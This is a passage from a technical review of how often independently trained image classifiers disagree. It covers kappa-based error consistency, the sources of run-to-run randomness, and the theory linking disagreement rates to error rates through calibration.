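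The factor equals 1 whenever the copied model is right half the time. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend that experiments comparing networks with people use images that people label correctly about half the time. Later in the paper, they give the practical advice to aim for an accuracy near 75% and stay below 90%. The 75% target is a compromise, because kappa is easiest to interpret at 50% but human participants also need to stay motivated.

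### How precise a published kappa is

Many papers report kappa without a margin of error. Klein and colleagues estimate one by bootstrapping. They randomly draw images from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the test set. They then recalculate kappa from the sampled images' pairs of right/wrong results and repeat the process many times. The middle 95% of the kappa values form the confidence interval.

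Confidence intervals for kappa are wide in experiments with human participants. In simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, they span about 0.2 even with 400 images, which is roughly the size of the gap between humans and machines in an influential 2021 study. Estimates of kappa are also too low when there are few images and accuracy is close to 0% or 100%, because in some samples one classifier gets every image right or every image wrong, which makes kappa zero. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per classifier.

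Comparisons between networks can be more precise because researchers can run both on a full test set. By a normal approximation, the 95% interval for the ImageNet pair is about 0.76 ± 0.007 with 50,000 images, but would be about ± 0.12 with only 160. Like McNemar's test, this interval treats the two trained networks as fixed, so it does not include the variation from retraining with new seeds.

Klein and colleagues then reanalysed the 2021 study, which compared 52 networks with human observers on 17 kinds of image distortion. Its main conclusion, that people were more consistent with each other than networks were with people, still held. The ranking of the networks was less certain, because every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours. Still, Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in reverse order, averaged 0.88 between the original ranking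 and the resampled ones, which means about 94% of pairs kept their order.

Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by their similarity to the brain, uses the same human data. It doesn't store the networks' answers to individual images, so Klein and colleagues simulated those answers with the copying model, assuming plausible accuracies. A network trained on pairs of images and captions came first, but any of the others in the top ten could have been second.

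A small difference in kappa between two networks is weak evidence unless the paper gives a confidence interval. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images that Klein co-wrote, reports kappas of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people. Klein and colleagues list it among the studies without confidence intervals.

Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 vision models on recognising objects from their silhouettes. Thirty-four were more accurate than the human observers, but only four of those were as consistent with people as people were with each other. The test had 80 images, far fewer than Klein and colleagues recommend. Athreya and Malladi argue that the result is not an artefact, because accuracy does not determine kappa. However, accuracy does limit kappa, whose maximum falls as a model's accuracy rises further above that of the human observers.

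### Correlating the evidence behind the decision

Qian, Geisler and Wei propose decision variable correlation to separate consistency from accuracy. For two classes, say cats and dogs, they take a network's activity in the layer before the class scores and reduce it to 25 dimensions. They then find the direction that best separates the classes. An image's position along that direction, its decision variable, shows how cat-like or dog-like the image is for that network. The measure is the correlation between two networks' decision variables across images of the same class, corrected for noise and averaged over all classes and pairs of classes. The same method works for recordings from an animal's brain.

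Kappa also depends on where each model sets the boundary between classes. In a simulation, Qian and colleagues gave two observers the same growing preference for one class. Accuracy fell and kappa changed strongly, but the decision variable correlation stayed the same. They think such shared biases explain some of the very high kappas between networks that Geirhos and colleagues reported. That study converted 1,000 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones by averaging probabilities, which favoured some of the broad classes. When Qian and colleagues instead fitted a new classifier for the broad classes, the kappas between networks largely agreed with the decision variable correlations.

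This insensitivity to bias is a drawback when measuring churn. Two networks can rank all images identically from most cat-like to most dog-like, yet label many of them differently because they place the cutoff between cat and dog at different points. The measure also requires access to the networks' internal activity, and it describes what a newly fitted linear classifier could read from that activity rather than the labels the networks produce.

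### Which wrong label

Error consistency, measured by kappa, doesn't distinguish between two models giving the same wrong label and giving different wrong labels. The two ImageNet runs are both wrong on the same 19.5% of images. Churn would be 8.9% if they always chose the same wrong label on those images and 28.5% if they never did, but kappa would be 0.76 in either case.

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures that take the wrong labels into account. One of them, misclassification agreement, is Cohen's kappa calculated only on the images that both models get wrong. The two ImageNet runs were both wrong on 19.5% of images and chose the same wrong label on 13.3%, or 68% of their shared errors. Chance agreement is close to zero with so many classes, so misclassification agreement is about 0.68. The measure becomes unreliable when shared errors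 are rare. Two of the CIFAR-10 networks described earlier share only about 360 errors on the whole test set, compared with about 9,800 for the ImageNet pair.

Class-level error divergence compares how two models distribute their errors among classes, such as how many of the cats each one gets wrong it labels as dogs and how many as ships. Xu and colleagues use it to compare results from different sets of images, because it doesn't match errors image by image. For the same reason, it can miss churn completely. If one model mistakes only the first cat in a test set for a dog, and another mistakes only the second, the divergence is zero even though the models label both images differently.

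*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) combines the two approaches for language models. It applies kappa to the answers themselves, as in the label-based version above, but adjusts the expected agreement for the models' accuracies.

The table lists the main measures and their values for the ImageNet pair. A dash means the value depends on more than the shares of right, wrong and matching labels.

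| Measure | Question | ImageNet pair | Needs true labels? | Includes wrong-to-wrong changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | How many images get a different label? | 15.2% | No | Yes |
| Churn within its possible range | How close is churn to the maximum for these accuracies? | 32% | Yes | Yes |
| Cohen's kappa on labels | Do the labels match more often than unrelated labels would? | 0.85 | No | Yes |
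| Surrogate churn (α = 1) | How far apart are the rescaled probabilities? | 35.0% | No | Yes, through the probabilities |
| Symmetric KL divergence | How far apart are the probabilities? | – | No | Yes, through the probabilities |
| Correctness disagreement | On how many images is exactly one model right? | 8.9% | Yes | No |
| Negative flip rate | How many new mistakes does the second model make? | 4.5% | Yes | No |
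| Relative negative flip rate | How does that compare with unrelated errors? | 24% | Yes | No |
| Error consistency | Do the models fail on the same images more than their accuracies imply? | 0.76 | Yes | No |
| Misclassification agreement | When both are wrong, do they choose the same label? | about 0.68 | Yes | Yes |
| Class-level error divergence | Do the models confuse the same classes? | – | Yes | Only if the totals per class differ |
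| Decision variable correlation | Do the models' internal signals rank images of a class alike? | – | Yes | No |

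## Training the same network twice: experiments that isolate the sources of chance

If training is long enough, any single source of chance can produce about as much churn as all of them together. Researchers found this by training the same network many times with every random choice fixed except one, then counting how often the runs labeled the same image differently.

### What varies from run to run

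Starting weights are usually drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. Most recipes shuffle the training set before every pass, so each batch contains a different mix of images. For augmentation, a common CIFAR-10 recipe adds a four-pixel border to each photograph, cuts out a random 32-by-32 square and mirrors some of the results. There are 81 possible positions for the square, each mirrored or not, which gives 162 possible versions of each photograph. Many recipes also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step.

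A seed can fix all four of these, but not the fifth source, the hardware's arithmetic. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In the usual 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each calculation among thousands of parallel threads and can combine their results in a different order on each run.

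Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found that run-to-run variation in GPU arithmetic changed the output of one operation by only 0.003%. Turning the variation off in cuDNN, a standard library of GPU routines, reduced speed by about 15%. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that with the variation left on, 1,000 GPU trainings of a small network for graph data produced 1,000 different sets of weights after only ten passes through the data. The settings that remove this variation work only within one type of GPU. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), networks trained on different types, such as Nvidia's V100 and H100, can have similar accuracy but very different predictions.

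### Varying one source at a time

Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 five times under each of several conditions. They controlled image order and augmentation together by storing the augmented images in sequence and replaying them in every run. Accuracy was close to 91.7% throughout.

| Processor | Held fixed | Churn |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | Nothing | 7.96% |
| CPU | Image order and augmentation | 7.87% |
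| CPU | Starting weights | 5.74% |
| CPU | All of these | 0% |
| GPU | Image order and augmentation | 7.73% |
| GPU | Starting weights | 5.85% |
| GPU | All of these | 3.7% |

With everything fixed, training on an ordinary processor (CPU) produced the same network every time. On GPUs, where the order of additions can vary between runs, the weights diverged within 100 steps, and the finished networks labelled 3.7% of the test images differently. This variation alone produced almost half of the usual churn.

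The effects of the sources are not additive. On the CPU, varying only the starting weights gave 7.87% churn, and varying only the order and augmentation gave 5.74%. Varying both gave 7.96%, far below the sum of 13.6%, so assigning each source a share of the total is misleading. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, Morin and Willetts (2020) found that the standard deviation of accuracy with fixed seeds was about 74% of that with different seeds, and concluded that GPU arithmetic is the main source of the variation. Their result shows that GPU arithmetic alone can produce most of the spread, but starting weights alone might produce just as much.

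Summers and Dinneen tested more sources of chance separately. They trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs (passes through the data), 100 times for each source. The baseline accuracy was 90.0%.

| What varied | Churn | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 10.7% | 0.23 |
| Image order | 10.6% | 0.25 |
| Augmentation | 10.7% | 0.23 |
| GPU arithmetic (cuDNN) | 10.5% | 0.22 |
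| All of these | 10.7% | 0.26 |
| One bit of one starting weight | 10.6% | 0.21 |

GPU arithmetic produced almost as much churn as a completely new set of starting weights.

### Changing one weight by one bit

The last row of the table comes from a search for the smallest change that has the full effect. Summers and Dinneen changed one weight in the first layer to the next number that the 32-bit format can represent, and kept everything else fixed. This could change a weight from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, for example.

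In their first example, the accuracies of the original and altered networks differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 points after two and 10.42 points after three, but by only 0.12 points at the end of training. Across 100 runs, each with a one-bit change to a randomly chosen weight, two trained networks still labeled 10.6% of the test images differently on average.

The result also held on ImageNet, where 20 runs of a ResNet-18 had 20.6% churn after one-bit changes and 20.7% when all sources of chance varied. It was weaker on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which the network was 99% accurate. There, one-bit changes gave 0.30% churn, compared with 0.56% for all sources.

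Fixing the seeds therefore helps repeat a run exactly, but is unlikely to keep labels stable when anything else changes. Adding one training image changes the weights by far more than one bit, so retraining with the old seed should produce about as much churn as retraining with a new seed.

### How training magnifies a tiny difference

Take two copies of a network whose weights differ by a tiny amount $\delta$, and give both the same batch. Each copy moves against its own gradient, and the gradients differ slightly because the weights do. To a first approximation, the difference after the step is

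$$\delta_{\text{new}} \approx (I - \eta H)\,\delta$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $I$ is the identity matrix and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes its curvature. In a direction with curvature $\lambda$, each step multiplies the difference by $1 - \eta\lambda$. The difference shrinks if the loss curves upwards like a valley and the step is not too large. It grows if the loss curves downwards, which makes $\lambda$ negative, or if the step is so large that it overshoots the valley ($\eta\lambda > 2$).

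A network with two weights, applied one after the other, can show the growth. Let its output be $w_1 w_2$, its target 1 and its loss $\frac{1}{2}(1 - w_1 w_2)^2$. Near zero, each step adds about $\eta w_2$ to $w_1$ and $\eta w_1$ to $w_2$, so the sum of the weights grows by a factor of $1 + \eta$. Both weights end up positive if the sum starts slightly above zero and negative if it starts slightly below. With a step size of 0.1, a difference of one ten-billionth grows to about 1 in roughly 240 steps. Both solutions give the same output in this example, but large networks end up with different predictions, as the churn figures above show.

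A linear model has no layers between the pixels and the class scores. Its cross-entropy loss is convex, so a small difference between two training runs can't grow if the steps are small enough. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in a linear model, none of its predictions on the test set changed. Adding one hidden layer produced 23.4% churn if the layer was fully connected and 6.4% if it was convolutional.

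Linear models can still have churn from other causes. When all sources of chance varied, the linear models disagreed on 5.5% of the images, but they disagreed on only 0.5% when only the starting weights varied. This is probably because image order and augmentation keep changing the weights until the end of training, while the effect of the starting weights fades.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied when during training deep networks are most sensitive to small changes in their weights. They trained a network up to a chosen moment, copied it, slightly changed the copy's weights, and trained both with identical batches and augmentation. Their main measure was the loss barrier, the largest rise in loss along a straight line between the two final sets of weights. A high barrier means the networks have settled in separate low-loss regions.

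For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start of training reliably produced a barrier. The same small changes had much less effect when made after only 0.5% of training. Halfway through, only very large changes, about a tenth of the scale of the starting weights, produced one. Reordering the copy's units to match the original as closely as possible did not lower the barriers, so the two networks probably weren't the same solution with its units in a different order. The distance between their weights did not grow exponentially during training, as it would have if the curvature had stayed constant. The formula above therefore explains why differences can grow, but doesn't predict how fast they grow over a full training run.

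Summers and Dinneen kept training identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs and then let one source of chance vary, which still gave nearly the full spread in accuracy. This can be reconciled with Kwok and colleagues' finding about timing because the experiments added different amounts of noise. Kwok and colleagues made one change and then removed all other noise, whereas Summers and Dinneen's source kept adding new differences at every later step, and a network that can withstand one small change can still drift under thousands.

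Kwok and colleagues made training less sensitive by using larger batches, a wider and shallower network, or a longer warm-up, the initial period in which the step size increases. Even combining the wider network with the longer warm-up did not eliminate the barriers caused by changes at the very start of training.

### Do starting weights or image order matter more?

Published studies disagree about whether starting weights or image order matters more. As Jordan recounts, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan found in *Deep Ensembles* (2019) that starting weights affected churn more, at a step size below the best one. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues reported the opposite ranking in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), a study of variation in performance. Bhojanapalli and colleagues agree with Fort and colleagues, while Summers and Dinneen found no difference between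 the two sources.

*Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger effect of image order. The researchers trained a small convolutional network to tell four kinds of vehicle from four kinds of animal in CIFAR-10, and reported the lowest and highest churn among pairs of runs.

| Study | Network | Only starting weights vary | Only image order varies | Both vary |
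|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhojanapalli and colleagues (CPU) | ResNet-32 | 7.9% | 5.7% (with augmentation) | 8.0% |
| Summers and Dinneen | ResNet-14 | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.7% (with augmentation and GPU arithmetic) |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Small convolutional network | 3.4–6.0% | 2.7–14.7% | 4.1–14.8% |

The wide range for image order in the last row comes from unusual runs. Some orders produced poor networks, the worst of them 87.9% accurate, while no choice of starting weights gave less than 90.4%. Two networks with very different accuracies must have substantial churn. When Banerjee and colleagues compared only pairs in which both networks had a typical distribution of scores, churn was 2.7–6.7% when image order varied and 3.4–6.0% when starting weights did, so most of the contrast disappeared. They used a constant step size, whereas many recipes reduce it towards the end. A constant step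 size gives the last batches more influence on the final weights, which may be why some orders did so badly.

Training length can also change the result. Jordan repeated the experiment of Summers and Dinneen on CIFAR-10 with separate seeds for starting weights, image order and augmentation. After one epoch, varying any single source gave 25–40% less variance in accuracy than varying all three. After 64 epochs, the difference had disappeared. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.158 percentage points when only the starting weights varied and 0.160 when all three sources varied, over 4,000 runs each.

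Jordan also tested the effect of a tiny change by multiplying one starting weight by 1.001. In short training runs, this produced 7.0–7.5% churn, compared with about 8.5% for entirely different seeds. After 128 epochs, the figures were 5.14% and 5.19%. Longer training lowered total churn as accuracy improved, but it also gave the tiny change time to affect predictions almost as much as different seeds did.

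Given these results, neither source is likely to be more important in general. After short training, churn still depends on the size of the initial disturbance, but after long training it is about the same for every disturbance. This may explain why Bhojanapalli and colleagues found less churn from image order, though they did not test the effect of training length. A small step size seems a less likely explanation, because when Summers and Dinneen cut their maximum step size to a quarter, churn was 11.6% from image order and 11.7% from starting weights.

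A newer ablation also found little difference between sources of chance on images. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained 100 networks for each source, including dropout. They measured ambiguity, the share of images on which at least two networks in a set disagree. With a ResNet-20, ambiguity reached about 50% on CIFAR-10 and mostly stayed below 20% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The source made much less difference than in their experiments on tabular data, where starting weights clearly caused the most disagreement. But the tabular experiments used a different kind of network, so the contrast may not be due to the data.

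### Does pretraining lower churn?

Developers of many image classifiers now start with a network already trained on a large collection of images, rather than with random weights. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own task. All runs start from the same weights, except in a new final layer. Pretraining makes vision networks less sensitive to small changes, but there is little evidence that it lowers churn more than better accuracy alone would.

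Kwok and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, and vice versa. Fine-tuning was generally far more stable than training from scratch, especially after full pretraining. In some language models, however, more pretraining made fine-tuning less stable. They also fine-tuned vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and again found that earlier and larger changes led to higher barriers. But barriers are an imperfect guide to churn, because two networks with no barrier between them can still label individual images differently.

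Banerjee and colleagues measured churn directly in a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, using the same vehicle-or-animal task. Each of the five networks they list differed from the others on an average of 45 to 49 of the 8,000 test images, or about 0.6%. For the small network trained from scratch, the figure was 5.7–6.9%.

Most of this tenfold drop comes from the transformers' higher accuracy. They were right on about 99.2% of the images, so two of them could differ on at most 1.6%. The small networks were about 91% accurate, so two of them could differ on up to roughly 18%. In both cases, churn was between about a third and two fifths of its maximum. The experiment is also weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, because Banerjee and colleagues trained only the transformer's final layer. This is equivalent to fitting a linear model to fixed features, so small differences could not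 grow through deeper layers.

In *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) fine-tuned pretrained networks on ImageNet with 50 seeds. Accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, and the best and worst seeds were about 0.5 points apart. Picard did not report churn, but the coin-toss rule from earlier gives a rough estimate. If errors on different images are independent, a standard deviation of 0.1 points on the 50,000 validation images means that exactly one of two runs is right on about 10% of them. For the ImageNet networks trained from scratch, the figure was similar, at 8.9%. The estimate is too high if some seeds produced better networks, but it does not suggest that starting from the same pretrained weights removes most flips.

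The choice of pretrained network may matter more than the fine-tuning seed. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) compared networks that were pretrained with either DINO or MAE and then fine-tuned to recognise bird species. The visual concepts learned by two DINO networks with different fine-tuning seeds had an average similarity of about 0.89, compared with about 0.80 for a DINO and an MAE network. The comparison covered a few networks' internal features and did not directly measure differences in their labels.

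Sensitivity to the seed also differs between pretrained networks. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) fine-tuned four of them on chest X-rays with three additional seeds and measured AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive image above a random negative one. The standard deviation was at most 0.001 for two of the networks, 0.006 for the third and 0.014 for the fourth. Three seeds are too few for precise estimates, and predictions for individual images can change even if AUROC stays the same.

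## Why the disagreement rate is often close to the error rate

Two runs that each misclassify a share *e* of the test images can disagree on any share from 0 to 2*e*. In many experiments, they disagree on a share close to *e*. The CIFAR-10 networks of Summers and Dinneen, for example, were wrong on 10.0% of the test images and disagreed on 10.7%. This pattern holds on some datasets but not on ImageNet. Where it holds, anyone can estimate a network's accuracy by training it twice and comparing the two runs' predictions on unlabelled images.

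### Separate training data and shared training data

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, found that the agreement between two classifiers is close to their accuracy. For example, two networks that are each right on half the images in a ten-class problem would agree on about half the images. They would agree on only 0.5² + 0.5²/9 = 28% if their errors were unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong classes, and on far more than half if both had learned nearly the same thing.

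In one study, researchers trained two classifiers with identical settings on non-overlapping parts of a training set. They tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, kernel methods (which compare a new image with the training images), and decision trees on 92 small datasets. The rate at which the two classifiers agreed roughly matched their accuracy, even for poor classifiers, though some of the kernel results deviated.

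Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, then found that the match nearly holds when both networks see the same training images and differ only in their random choices. They call it the generalization disagreement equality. These are their averages over 100 ResNet-18 networks per row, each trained on 10,000 images:

| What differed between the networks | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 disagreement | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 disagreement |
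|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 68.2% | 69.8% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| Image order only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 67.9% | 58.8% |

The disagreement rate was slightly higher than the error rate when the models were trained on separate images. When they were trained on shared images, it was lower than the error rate by about 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 9 on CIFAR-100.

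Jiang and colleagues also varied the network's width, step size, batch size and other settings on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. When two networks were trained on the same images, their error rate was typically 1 to 1.3 times their disagreement rate. Settings with higher error also had more disagreement, and the squared correlation (R²) was generally above 0.85. Part of this correlation came from mixing networks trained with and without augmentation. Within either group on CIFAR-10, R² was lower, about 0.73, for networks that differed only in the order they saw the training images.

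### Easy and hard images are not enough

The simplest explanation would be that every image is either easy or hard, and that all runs label the easy images correctly and guess at random on the hard ones. With ten classes, each run would be wrong on 90% of the hard images and any two runs would differ on 90% of them, so the error and disagreement rates would be equal.

Nakkiran and Bansal tested this with many ResNet-18 networks, each trained on 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images. If the explanation were right, either all of the networks or about a tenth of them would label each test image correctly. For many images, the fraction was in between.

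Error and disagreement also differ on individual images. If every run calls a certain cat a dog, the error on that image is 100% and the disagreement is zero. If 80% of runs label a cat correctly and the rest say "dog", the error is 20%, but two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. The overall rates can therefore be equal only if images with more error than disagreement offset those with less.

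### Class-wise calibration and the two-class proof

Jiang and colleagues show that this balance follows if the runs' votes are calibrated. Let $h_k(x)$ be the share of runs that give image $x$ the label $k$. The runs satisfy class-wise calibration if, for every class $k$ and every share $q$,

$$P\left(Y = k \mid h_k(X) = q\right) = q$$

where $Y$ is the true label. Of all the images that 80% of runs call a cat, for example, 80% must really be cats.

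With two classes, cat and dog, the proof takes four steps:

1. Take all the images that a share $q$ of runs label "cat". The remaining share, $1-q$, label them "dog".
2. Two independent runs disagree on such an image if the first says "cat" and the second "dog", or the reverse. The probability is $q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$.
3. By calibration, a share $q$ of these images are cats and a share $1-q$ are dogs. A run mislabels each cat with probability $1-q$ and each dog with probability $q$. Its expected error on the group is $q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$.
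4. Expected error and expected disagreement are equal for every value of $q$, so they are also equal over the whole test set.

Suppose each of 100 images is labeled a cat by 80% of runs and a dog by the other 20%. If 80 of the images are cats and 20 are dogs, a run mislabels 16 cats and 16 dogs on average, or 32 images in all. Two runs also disagree on 32 images on average. The error rate matches the 32% disagreement rate only across the whole group, since it is 20% on each cat and 80% on each dog. The two rates match because the true labels have the same mix of cats and dogs as another run's labels, so comparing a run with the truth gives the same result on average as comparing it with another run.

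### The general theorem

Jiang and colleagues prove the equality for any number of classes, any learning method and any source of randomness. The test images may even come from a different source than the training images, provided the votes are calibrated on them. The theorem needs only a weaker condition, class-aggregated calibration, which pools the classes:

$$\frac{\sum_k P\left(Y = k,\; h_k(X) = q\right)}{\sum_k P\left(h_k(X) = q\right)} = q$$

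Votes for cats can then be overconfident if underconfident votes for another class offset them. In the experiments, calibration was less regular for single classes than for all classes together.

*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) gives a shorter proof. A run's expected accuracy is the average share of votes that go to the true label. The expected agreement between two runs is the average share of votes that go to the label chosen by a randomly drawn run. Under class-aggregated calibration, these two vote shares have the same distribution, so expected accuracy equals expected agreement.

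If calibration is imperfect, the gap between expected error and expected disagreement is at most the class-aggregated calibration error. This measure adds up how far the votes depart from calibration over all values of $q$. It was about 0.10 for the CIFAR-10 runs that shared their training images, so the gap could have been about 10 percentage points, but it was only 3.

Calibration guarantees that the disagreement rate equals the error rate, but the two can also be equal without it. Suppose there are two classes, and 10% of runs vote for class A on each image in one half of the data, while 20% do so on each image in the other half. Disagreement is 18% on the first half and 32% on the second, or 25% overall. If the votes are calibrated, 10% of the first half and 20% of the second belong to class A, and the error is also 25%. The error is still 25% if those shares are instead 25% and 0%, although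 the votes are then badly calibrated.

The theorem concerns averages over many runs, so it does not guarantee that a single pair's disagreement rate will match the error rate. In practice, single pairs came fairly close. In one set of CIFAR-10 experiments, the two rates differed by 11% on average for a single pair, relative to their mean. Averaging four pairs reduced the difference to 3%.

The theorem also does not explain why the votes of separately trained networks should be calibrated. Jiang and colleagues observed this in their experiments but did not derive it. Other studies have found ensembles to be well calibrated too. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (2024), for example, reports better calibration for ensembles than for their members on photographs of faces and on chest X-rays. But most such studies average the networks' probabilities instead of counting votes, and check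 only the top class. (Calibrated votes would also determine how much accuracy varies between runs, through a formula that Jordan derives.)

Another open question is why new starting weights have almost the same effect as new training images. According to Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), different starting weights can lead networks to rely on different features of the same images. Jiang and colleagues consider this a promising explanation but did not test it.

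### The equality fails on ImageNet

We can check this on five datasets using the ten-run experiments of Bhojanapalli and colleagues. The last two columns come from the five-group split calculated earlier.

| Dataset | Error | Churn | Churn divided by error | Negative flips | Same wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.95 | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| SVHN | 12.8% | 14.3% | 1.11 | 5.1% | 3.8% |
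| CIFAR-100 | 26.7% | 26.8% | 1.00 | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| iNaturalist | 39.0% | 27.0% | 0.69 | 5.8% | 17.8% |
| ImageNet | 24.0% | 15.2% | 0.63 | 4.5% | 13.3% |

Churn is close to error on both CIFAR datasets, and the match does not depend on one particular training recipe. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues removed weight decay, a penalty on large weights, error and churn both rose to 8.4% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, error rose to 31.4% and churn to 32.2%. But churn is lower than error on ImageNet and iNaturalist. Estimating error from churn would give an accuracy of 85% instead of 76% on ImageNet, and 73% instead of 61% on iNaturalist.

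The five groups show what the equality requires. Churn is $P + N + W$ and the first run's error is $P + W + S$, so

$$\text{Churn} - \text{Error} = N - S$$

Churn equals error only if negative flips ($N$) are as common as images to which both runs give the same wrong label ($S$). With two classes and equal accuracy, the second run would then repeat half of the first run's mistakes. On CIFAR-100, $N$ and $S$ are both 8.4%. On ImageNet and iNaturalist, $S$ is about three times $N$.

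*It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) connects the equality of disagreement and error to the classical split of prediction error into bias and variance. If each label is written as a list of zeros with a 1 in the position of the chosen class, disagreement is the variance of the runs' labels around their average. Error is half the expected squared distance between a run's label and the true one, which is half the sum of squared bias and variance, so error equals disagreement only if squared bias equals variance. The ImageNet runs have an error of 0.240 and a variance of 0.152, so their squared bias is 2 × 0.240 − 0.152 = 0.328, more than twice the variance. Most of their error therefore comes from mistakes that many runs share.

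The theorem implies that the votes of the ImageNet runs aren't calibrated. The class-aggregated calibration error must be at least as large as the gap, which is 0.088 on ImageNet and 0.12 on iNaturalist. The votes are overconfident. A label chosen by one ImageNet run gets 85% of the other runs' votes on average but is right only 76% of the time.

The disagreement rate may fall below the error rate when networks don't fit all their training labels. Nakkiran and Bansal state their conjecture for classifiers that fit the training set perfectly, and the networks of Jiang and colleagues nearly did so. In one of Nakkiran and Bansal's experiments, networks were trained to separate animals from objects, but 30% of the cats in the training set were labeled "object". A network trained until it fitted these labels also classified about 30% of new cats as objects. If different runs make these classifications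 independently, they disagree on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the cats. If the test labels contain the same noise, each run's error rate on cats is also 42%. A network that stops training before it fits the noise can classify every cat as an animal. Its error rate on cats is then only 30%, but its disagreement with other such networks is zero.

A ResNet-50 trained with a standard ImageNet recipe usually does not fit all 1.28 million training images, so it may behave more like the second network. This would explain the low churn and the many shared mistakes, but the churn figures alone can't confirm it. Incorrect or ambiguous test labels could have a similar effect, because every run may choose the same reasonable answer and have it marked wrong.

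Shared training images also lower disagreement, as the 9-point gap on CIFAR-100 showed. But they can't be a sufficient explanation, because the CIFAR-100 runs by Bhojanapalli and colleagues also shared all their training images and had no gap.

The disagreement rate will also diverge from the error rate if something reduces disagreement more than it reduces error. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained pairs of CIFAR-100 networks to match each other's outputs, disagreement between separate training runs fell from 26.8% to 17.7%, but error fell only from 26.7% to 23.4%.

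### Kirsch and Gal's objection

Kirsch and Gal object that using the theorem in practice is circular. Disagreement reliably estimates error if the votes are calibrated on the new images, but checking this requires the true labels, and someone who has those can measure the error directly. Without labels, one has to assume that votes calibrated on one set of images are also calibrated on another.

Kirsch and Gal tested this assumption with 25 Wide ResNet networks trained on CIFAR-10. The test images came from CIFAR-10 and from CINIC-10, which adds downsized ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. They first measured calibration on the images with the least disagreement, then gradually added images with more. All three measures of calibration error rose as disagreement increased, and they were higher overall on CINIC-10. Experiments on ImageNet and on drawings and paintings gave similar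 results. The guarantee is therefore weakest on the images where an estimate of the error would be most useful.

The gap between error and disagreement, however, levelled off instead of growing in the same way, and error rose almost in a straight line with disagreement. Kirsch and Gal conclude that the relationship is real but that the calibration measures don't explain it.

Jiang and colleagues accepted the point about labels and added it to the final version of their paper. They also suggest that calibration can perhaps be assumed when the test images come from the same source as the training images. The ImageNet runs contradict this, because the gap was almost nine points on the standard validation images.

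Later work gives little reason to assume that classifiers are calibrated on unfamiliar images either. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found a trade-off between calibration on familiar images and calibration on shifted ones, regardless of model size.

*SupportCal* (2026) tries to improve language models' calibration without labels by comparing a finished model with the base model it was trained from. The two models disagreed on a median of 29% of questions in a medical exam set and 47% in a mathematics set. Adding about half of the disputed questions to those the models agreed on improved calibration, but adding all of them with equal weight made it worse again. The method therefore gives each disputed question its own weight.

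*ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for predicting accuracy on unfamiliar data, tests more directly whether disagreement is useful without calibration. It includes ImageNet-R, which has drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and RxRx1, which has microscope images of cells. Calibration was poor on ImageNet-R and much worse on RxRx1, but agreement still ranked models by accuracy almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.93 on ImageNet-R and 0.98 on RxRx1. However, a good ranking only requires that less accurate models disagree more, so the error estimates could still all be far too low.

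### Estimating accuracy on new kinds of images

Disagreement can underestimate error badly when the new images differ from the training images. Jiang and colleagues measured both on PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches with the same seven classes. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks, pretrained on ImageNet, on one kind of picture and tested them on the others. A selection of the results:

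| Trained on | Tested on | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoons | Photographs | 13.6% | 13.3% |
| Cartoons | Art | 25.6% | 25.3% |
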